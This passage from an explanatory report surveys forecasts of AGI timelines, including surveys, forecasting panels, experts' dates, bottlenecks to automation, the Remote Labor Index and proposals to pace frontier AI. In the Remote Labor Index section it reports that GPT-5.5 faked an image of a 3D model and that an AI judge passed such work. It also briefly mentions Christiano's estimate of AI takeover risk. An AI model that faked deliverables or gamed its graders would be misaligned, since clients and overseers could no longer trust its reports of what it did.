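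How much the report should change someone's mind depends on how much they trusted the old model. Suppose the old model gave a 4% chance that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, and that METR would report such a figure 60% of the time if it was true and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The report would then raise the chance to 20%. If the model's estimate was too low and should have been 15%, the report would raise it to about 51%. Both cases justify a large update, but the filter goes too far by treating 1.7 as an established fact.

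In another post, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks anyone who needed METR's report to shorten their timelines should have done so months earlier, because the companies had been saying much the same thing. He points out that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can move a date a great deal, so people should prepare for both 2027 and later dates.

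Naam objects to what the forecasts assume AI can do now. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates, by more than a hundredfold, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Making up a hundredfold error would take about seven doublings of task length, or two years at METR's current pace and nearly four at its older one. An error of that size would therefore rule out the scenario's dates, but it would not make AGI distant unless Naam is also right that real-world progress is slower.

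All the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group had been unclear about this condition until August, when it adopted it explicitly. For example, if its members give a milestone a 60% chance by some date under this condition, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, the overall chance is 42%. Lifland and colleagues want such a slowdown because they think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe.

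Sarma and colleagues had already called for independent teams to test influential forecasting models as rigorously as scientists test climate models. Such teams could start testing the AI Futures Model by giving it only the data available in 2024 or 2025 and comparing its predictions with what happened next.

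## Surveys, forecasting panels and the record of past predictions

Most forecasts based on computing power and measured trends come from a small number of people who know one another's work. Surveys reach thousands of AI researchers, who understand the technology but usually have little practice at forecasting.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

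One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and consider only feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A smaller group was asked about full automation of labor, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

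Those answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

| Survey taken | 50% chance of machines better at every task | 50% chance of machines better at every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
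| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date later, from 2062 to 2076. The large shift toward earlier dates came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

For the newest wave, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got replies from about 10%, and analyzed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. These researchers see unreleased models, so having too few of them in the sample may make the forecast dates too late. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups they compared had responded at similar rates. This is some evidence against response bias, but people with strong opinions about AGI may still have been more likely to reply.

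Respondents in 2023 were divided on the argument for an intelligence explosion, and the median answer gave it roughly even odds of being broadly correct. They gave a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

### How wording changes the answer

Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to explain why respondents expected automating every occupation to take 56 years longer than automating every task. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but the two sets of questions differed in several ways. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest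 job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

The form of the question also affects the answers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines better at every task, the 50% point was 2040 (17 years away) in the first format and 2057 (34 years away) in the second. People with settled views would give matching answers in both formats, so evidently many respondents don't have a settled date in mind.

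The published date also depends on how researchers combine the answers. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. If three people give chances of 95%, 40% and 15% by 2047, the average is 50%, even though two of the three think the machines will probably come later. Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls.

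Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that the median respondent in 2023 gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be better than humans at every task by 2047.

### The LEAP panel

LEAP's experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI in two ways. The main text requires a system to outperform strong professionals in every desk job at a limited cost. A footnote requires it to beat top human performance on "the vast majority" of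 non-physical tasks, which demands more skill but allows exceptions.

LEAP's main definition is still much easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, so LEAP's date should be earlier. But even if one ignores the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century, LEAP's date of 2050 is eight years after the AI Impacts date of 2042. Who answers and how the question works must matter at least as much as the definition here.

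LEAP can settle the question by its panelists' agreement, but they could take until years after the event to agree. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and five years of argument about it should answer 2045. Questions about what a panel will say are also easy to misread. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute, which runs the panel, revised an early report after confusing such predictions with probabilities. If everyone gives a 30% chance to a scenario that would be obvious if it happened, the most likely share of panelists who will later say it happened is zero, not 30%.

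LEAP also asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already above the public's forecast and just below the experts'.

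The superforecasters expected a horizon of eight hours by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. If the ratio between Mythos Preview's horizons at 80% and 50% success also holds for GPT-6 Astra, Astra's horizon is already close to eight hours. This estimate is rough because METR has since added longer tasks.

### Metaculus and other forecasting groups

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. Its main AGI question requires a single system to meet four conditions:

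1. Pass as human in a two-hour conversation that includes text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it.
2. Average at least 90% on a broad multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in every subject.
3. Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.
4. Assemble a complicated model car with a robot.

In February 2026, forecasters on average gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. The median forecast in 2020 was 50 years away, but both 2026 dates were two years later than the dates forecast a year earlier. 80,000 Hours argues that the definition of AGI used in the forecast is too strict because it requires a robot, and that its other conditions are too easy because none requires long projects or new scientific ideas. Current models can probably meet the exam and programming conditions, so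 the forecast may now be more informative about robots than about office work or research.

Other groups have used the same definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a small team of very successful forecasters, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The definition therefore can't explain the 18-year difference. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain some of it, as may Samotsvety's greater knowledge of AI. But Samotsvety's members had also chosen to spend time on AI, and people who do that may be more inclined to expect AGI soon.

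### Dates from prominent researchers and company leaders

| Person | When | What they expect | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011, repeated in 2023 | Human-level AI | 50% by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | A system with all human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows development |

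Legg has kept the same date for the longest, and he repeated it in an interview with Patel. He defines human-level AI as a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with him, now gives a date close to Legg's but uses a much more demanding standard.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described his "country" as millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He gave the 90% figure to Patel. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thezvi (2026) adds that Amodei expects the "country" within a few years, possibly in 2026. The ten-year figure is therefore a cautious outer limit rather than his best guess.

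Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was speaking for himself when he said there was "a reasonable chance" of systems "much better than humans at almost everything" (quoted by thezvi, 2026, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's estimate as a one-in-three chance within a year. This estimate is compatible with a median several years away.

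His main reason is that AI may soon automate AI research, as it has automated mathematics (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by compute, but points out that it attracts far more investment. He also sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which is a different kind of forecast because it requires people to lose control of the systems as well as build them.

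Many well-informed people expect AGI to take longer. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and that his median for full automation is 2040.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 computers still could not do most jobs.

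Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts', and predictions that had already failed resembled those still open. A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to be exciting but too far off to check soon.

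The latest AI Impacts date was 18 years away when researchers gave it, and LEAP's expert median was 24 years away, so both fit the old pattern of predicting about twenty years. But the AI Impacts date was 45 years away in 2016, and it moved 19 years earlier over the next eight years. If researchers had kept answering "twenty years", the date would have moved a year later every year.

The record of old predictions is also biased against optimists. Under any definition of human-level AI that has not yet been met, every prediction whose date has passed was too early. A 1965 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2150 may prove much further off than Simon's, but nobody can show that it is wrong yet.

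### Forecasts scored in 2026

Recent forecasts have mostly been wrong in the other direction. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
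| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about FrontierMath, but hadn't expected a score of 97% until 2030. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. If scores double at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%.

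Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and AI experts did better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

Prominent optimists do much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one of its five settled predictions came true, a gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and the misses include predictions by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. But five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions. It also scores a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that is completely wrong. In early 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic, but thezvi rightly counts the prediction as wrong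 because it was not true of code in general.

### Do benchmark forecasts support AGI dates?

Forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics and programming, but were about right on GDP and employment. A definition of AGI based on jobs depends on abilities that these tests don't measure, such as learning a client's habits over several months. Someone who had correctly predicted 94% on FrontierMath would therefore still have to guess how much more AI must improve before it can do every desk job. 80,000 Hours points out that skill at predicting next year's events may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

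The record is more useful for finding mistakes in late dates. The pool of AI Impacts respondents that gave 2042 for every task also gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematical problem. People rarely solve such problems either, so the two dates don't strictly contradict each other. But researchers who expected AGI late because mathematical research seemed far away should move their dates earlier after the results of 2026. Those who expected it late because models don't learn on the job have much less reason to change their dates.

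### Interests, selection and herding

Company leaders profit when investors believe that AGI is near, but they also know more than outsiders about the next generation of models, so their predictions are still useful. Lengthening their timelines, as Todd does, rather than discarding them seems reasonable for predictions about the next year or two, but this correction has no track record for AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

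Even sincere forecasters can be an unrepresentative group. People who think AGI is close are more likely to join an AI company, work on AI safety or forecast on Metaculus. The mix of respondents also affects the results of broad surveys. In all three AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

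Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind, may have affected LEAP's forecasts. Its three groups disagreed by nine years about when AI would reach an eight-hour horizon, yet their medians for the end of 2026 were all about double the current figure. Panelists also change their minds slowly. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, 74% changed their answers by no more than one level on a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact.

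Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the published dates of well-known forecasters. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved later, including Amodei, Kokotajlo and the Metaculus community, and only Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. They may have been reacting sensibly to the same new models, but a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next change should already have made it. Zvi makes a similar complaint about those who waited for METR's November report.

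That report contributed to the new forecasts of both Christiano and Lifland and colleagues, who now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The day after Patel published his interview with Christiano, the researcher Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the interview had added to his reasons for expecting shorter timelines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the people in this field are closely connected. Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Christiano, for example. Outsiders also can't see most of the data behind the report.

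Such connections can make an average of forecasts less reliable. If n forecasters are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent forecasters. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, but it is unlikely to be small when most of the group cites the same redacted report.

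## What could delay AGI outside the research lab

AI could become excellent at research and still take many years to match people across the economy. Some necessary work may be unusually hard to automate, employers may be slow to adopt systems that already work, and companies or governments may decide to hold development back. The forecasters who cite METR's report, however, mostly expect AI research to speed up and everything else to follow.

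### One slow step in a chain

Suppose an architect spends 100 hours on a house: 40 on drawings, 30 on a 3D model, 20 on written specifications and 10 on meetings to find out what the clients want. AI then speeds up everything except the meetings. The speedup for the whole project is

speedup = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI can't speed up (here 0.1) and s is how many times faster the rest becomes.

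| Speedup of the other 90 hours | Total time | Speedup of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 hours | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 9.2 times |
| Instant | 10 hours | 10 times |

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can be done. The same limit applies to teams of AI agents. If only 1% of the time a job takes resisted automation, the job could be done at most 100 times faster. In AI research, experiments that need scarce chips could set this limit.

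The limit applies to each project, so a firm could still complete more than ten times as many houses by hiring more people to meet clients.

### Erdil on work that looks easy

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks the economy is full of such steps. His argument, made in a 2025 conversation with Barnett when both were researchers at Epoch AI, starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often do well at what people find hard, such as algebra, and badly at what people find easy, such as picking up a cup. The usual explanation is that our ability to see and move evolved over a very long time, while we have had almost no time to evolve an ability for algebra.

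Erdil also suggests using how much people differ in an ability to guess how much evolution has improved it. Chess programs needed roughly a 100,000-fold gain in computing power and software to go from ordinary club player to world champion. Human brains differ by far less than that, so evolution can't have been selecting hard for chess. But nearly everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, and the best aren't vastly better at it than the rest. Erdil takes such a narrow spread as a sign that evolution has already optimized the skill, which would make it harder for a machine to match. He accepts that there are counterexamples.

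He puts agency, common sense and the ability to adjust a plan in this second group. Employers constantly rely on these abilities but hardly notice them because almost every worker has them. In 2025 Claude could explain how to get through a cave in an old Pokémon game, but it took about three days to get out when it played the game itself. Erdil also thinks people underestimate how much a job involves. He told Patel in 2025 that travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels, so automating the bookings would leave most of the job undone. He thinks automating mathematics wouldn't transform technology either, because mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks.

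Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the automation startup Mechanize with Erdil, estimated that AI had gained roughly one major ability for every three orders of magnitude of growth in training compute. Over about ten years, compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had mastered complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning. He thought it might still need long-term coherence, agency and full understanding of images and sound, but that there was room for only three or four more orders of magnitude before AI would take up a sizable share of world output. At the earlier rate, that would be enough for about one more ability. Patel replied that turning base models into chatbots, and later into reasoning models, had taken only about 1% more compute each time. Besiroglu said those steps looked easy only because years of other work had made them possible.

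Erdil's dates have moved a long way:

| When he gave it | What he was forecasting | Median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI that can do any job a person could do remotely | About 40 years away |
| 2025, with Barnett | The same | About 30 years away |
| 2025, with Patel | AI that can do everything a remote worker can | Around 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The latest forecast has the earliest date, even though it is probably for the hardest achievement, if full automation includes physical work. In 2025, Barnett asked whether someone whose forecasts keep moving in the same direction should "update all the way". Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias. That answer is less convincing now that he has moved his forecast again.

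In the November 2026 debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil said they disagreed most over whether AI could keep improving its own software for long without more chips or new data. He doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect that it could.

Erdil's predictions for 2027 are harder to reconcile with his older argument. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online store with a huge variety of games, and control robots to fold laundry at about human speed. In 2025 he had said AI seemed very far from playing a generic new game from Steam, and Besiroglu had said that finishing one would give him a substantial reason to change his mind. Erdil also regards revenue as better evidence than mathematics. In 2023 he expected the leading companies to need about ten years to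 reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year, and by September 2026 the largest was at about $65 billion.

### What the Remote Labor Index measures

The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test of whether AI can do ordinary paid work on a computer. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. They include product designs, animated advertisements, data analysis and games. The test works like this:

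1. An AI agent receives the brief and the files that came with it, such as a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements.
2. It produces the finished work, such as a new floor plan and realistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom.
3. Three people compare this with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides.
4. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

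In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Many of the failures were crude, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The best score rose from 15.8% in July 2026 to 41.3% on November 10, when Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%.

Some of this rise comes from better test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the original spending limit as $30 per project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a newer setup with limits of $50 to $150, up to 24 hours of running time, and a second agent that criticizes the work until it is good enough. A paying customer could use the same setup, so the higher scores are a fair measure of what AI can do, but the rise overstates how much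 the models themselves have improved.

The Center for AI Safety has also pointed out that the best score doubles about every three months, but it can't double twice more, because 41.3% would become 165%. It is better to extrapolate the odds (successes per failure), which rose from 0.026 to 0.70 in 13 months. At that rate the best score would reach 90% around September 2027. This is a rough guess, since it depends heavily on one model that scored almost twice as much as any other.

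The index covers only part of remote work, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of it. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The freelancers also supplied briefs and files with enough information to finish the job. In the architect's project, the index covers the 90 hours of drawing, modeling and writing but not the 10 hours of meetings. An AI could therefore score 100% and still lack some of the abilities that Erdil considers hardest.

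Two other results partly support him. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate didn't fall as projects took people longer. Models could finish some art and coding projects that take a person hours, but failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. Difficulty for AI evidently doesn't match difficulty for people, as Moravec's paradox would predict, and a time horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to this kind of work. The Center also built an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model that was really a crude, misshapen block. Training a model on such a judge's scores would reward fakes.

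In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The results cover one small research organization, not the whole economy, but the tasks come from an actual workplace rather than a set of self-contained commissions.

The index makes it hard to believe that AI will need three decades to do well-specified projects on a computer, but it is much weaker evidence about whole jobs. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first may be close. At the current pace measured by METR, a time horizon of one work week would grow to four work weeks in about seven months, though only at 50% reliability.

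### AI as normal technology

Employers may take years to make good use of a system that can already do a job. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. They mean that it will spread through the economy as earlier technologies did. Narayanan's July 2026 talk, which appears in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), divides the process into four stages, with software engineering as the example:

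1. Capabilities: models get better at writing code.
2. Products: companies build coding agents that programmers can use.
3. Early adoption: programmers try the agents casually, then develop more careful ways of working with them.
4. Adaptation: organizations change around the technology. Companies might write their own software, for example, instead of buying it from a software company.

Narayanan thinks the fourth stage takes decades and has hardly begun even in software. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first swapped that engine for an electric one and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had learned to put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. This reorganization also required new labor laws and new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan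 expects people who treat AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers to repeat the owners' mistake.

The 2025 essay adds that testing and regulation cause the most delay where mistakes are dangerous. To learn whether an AI's treatment advice is safe, a hospital has to try it carefully on a small number of patients and wait to see how they do. Running more copies of the AI can't replace this trial, and regulators may want the results before they allow wider use.

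AI could shorten some of these delays because, unlike an electric motor, it can help a company adapt to it. An AI agent can use a company's existing software, write the code to connect it to other systems, and help train the staff. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue also suggests that customers aren't waiting 40 years to start buying. But there was still no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, which is what we would expect at this stage if Narayanan is right.

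The more important reply is that AI companies can use AI themselves before anyone else adopts it. Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers first, and the resulting progress to produce AI with expert ability in every other field by 2030. Slow adoption by hospitals and accounting firms would not delay that progress. Narayanan leaves room for this, since he says his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He denies only that any achievement in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

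Slow adoption would therefore delay the economic growth that Erdil and Barnett discussed, but it would have little direct effect on forecasts of when AI could do a job. Erdil's median for several years of economic growth above 5% was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Sarma and colleagues say the AI Impacts survey's date of 2116 for full automation of labor includes economic deployment, but the survey question was about what machines could do, so slow adoption doesn't explain that date.

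If adoption stalled, it could still delay AGI indirectly, because the labs would have less money and less experience to train on. Customers' payments finance the next data center, and many workplace skills have little good training data until AI is doing the work.

### Deliberate restraint

Smith (2026), an economist and blogger, describes the argument in San Francisco over whether to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow or pause AI before it can set off an intelligence explosion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* He doubts that this is the right thing to argue about, but by late autumn the leading companies were discussing it too.

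On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's loss, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7.0.

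Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems serious because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

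Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter limits in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* explains that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

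Local voters have gone further than Congress. On November 3 they sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 ballot measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count. They complained mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution rather than superintelligence.

| Limit | Status in early December 2026 | What it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposal, with no agreement among companies | Models that go too far beyond human ability |
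| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress, not law | Superintelligence, its precursors and advanced development |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Stated priority for the next Congress | AI that builds better AI |
| Local measures on data centers | Voters approved nearly all | Construction in particular places, in various ways |

Only the local measures have got past the proposal stage, and they do little to slow progress toward AGI because companies can build elsewhere. If a company lost a fifth of its compute to these measures but its compute grew fivefold a year, it would make up the loss in less than two months. Opposition that lowered the growth rate would cause a much longer delay. A hundredfold increase in compute takes about 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth, but 4.2 years at threefold.

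A company that stopped alone would delay the first AGI by no more than its lead over the next company, and perhaps by less if it kept using its best models internally. A national ban would be limited in the same way if other countries continued. In the debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil thought it was too early to pause, but both said that if making superintelligence go well will take a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonizing China. Restraint could become more popular as AI spreads. AI as Normal Technology warns of an even stronger political backlash if AI researchers accept that machines will do much of their work instead of setting clear boundaries.

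## Drugs, brain stimulation and genetic selection

If AGI arrives late, people will have longer to improve their own minds. They can already try drugs and weak electrical stimulation of the brain, and prospective parents can choose among embryos. Researchers have measured some gains from drugs and stimulation, but a gain on one test can mean very little for intelligence as a whole. They have so far only predicted the gains from embryo selection.

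### Single tasks and general ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones as different as vocabulary and mental rotation. Psychologists call this shared factor general cognitive ability. IQ tests estimate it by combining results from many tasks. Scores are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

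Practice can greatly improve one skill without improving others. Around 1980 the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson trained a student to repeat strings of digits. Over 20 months he went from seven digits to about 80, largely by treating them as running times, but he could still repeat only about six letters. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues pooled 87 papers on training working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. People got better at tasks like the ones they had practiced but showed no convincing improvement in reasoning or schoolwork.

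Schooling seems to do better. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year adds one to five IQ points, a useful benchmark for everything below.

### Stimulants and modafinil

Neurons release the signaling chemicals dopamine and norepinephrine and then take them back in. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, blocks this reuptake, so more of both chemicals stays active. Amphetamine blocks reuptake too, and also makes neurons release more of both. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, blocks dopamine reuptake more weakly, and researchers only partly understand how it keeps people awake.

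Researchers usually report a drug's effect as d, the difference between the average scores on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites a meta-analysis that found a d of 1.4 for methylphenidate's effect on memory in healthy people, enough to lift an average person above 92% of others. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* notes that the same research found no significant improvement in attention or executive function (planning and self-control). In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled a wider range of tests and found average effects of only 0.21 for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, and none for dextroamphetamine. An effect of 0.21 lifts an average person above about 58% of others. The clearest benefit may be for remembering material after a delay, according to *The impact of neuroscience on society*.

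Individual trials are often even less encouraging. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports no cognitive effect at any of several doses, though participants felt better. Many had near-perfect scores on the attention tests, so those tests had little room to show improvement. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts. The trial found no drug effect on many measures, although volunteers believed the drug had helped. It could have missed a small effect but was unlikely to miss a medium one.

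*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to everyday problem-solving. Volunteers had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. They found the best set about half the time, and methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil didn't significantly change that. On the drugs they spent longer and tried more moves, but the average value of their knapsacks fell. People who were above average on placebo tended to be below average on a drug. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to more random searching, so the drugs seem to have increased motivation but made the effort less productive.

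Stimulants help more when people are short of sleep, as *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* points out. This could matter a great deal to a surgeon on a night shift, but it mostly restores lost ability. Amphetamine and methylphenidate can be addictive, which is why the law restricts them tightly, while modafinil has a lower risk of abuse. Adults can consent to these risks, though a student whose classmates all take stimulants may not feel entirely free to refuse.

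### Weak currents through the skull

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) sends one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp, typically for about 20 minutes. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it slightly shifts their voltage so that they fire more or less readily. Researchers hope that this will strengthen the connections people use while practicing a task. In experiments on cadavers in 2018, Mihály Vöröslakos and colleagues found that skin, soft tissue and skull diverted about three-quarters of the current before it reached the brain.

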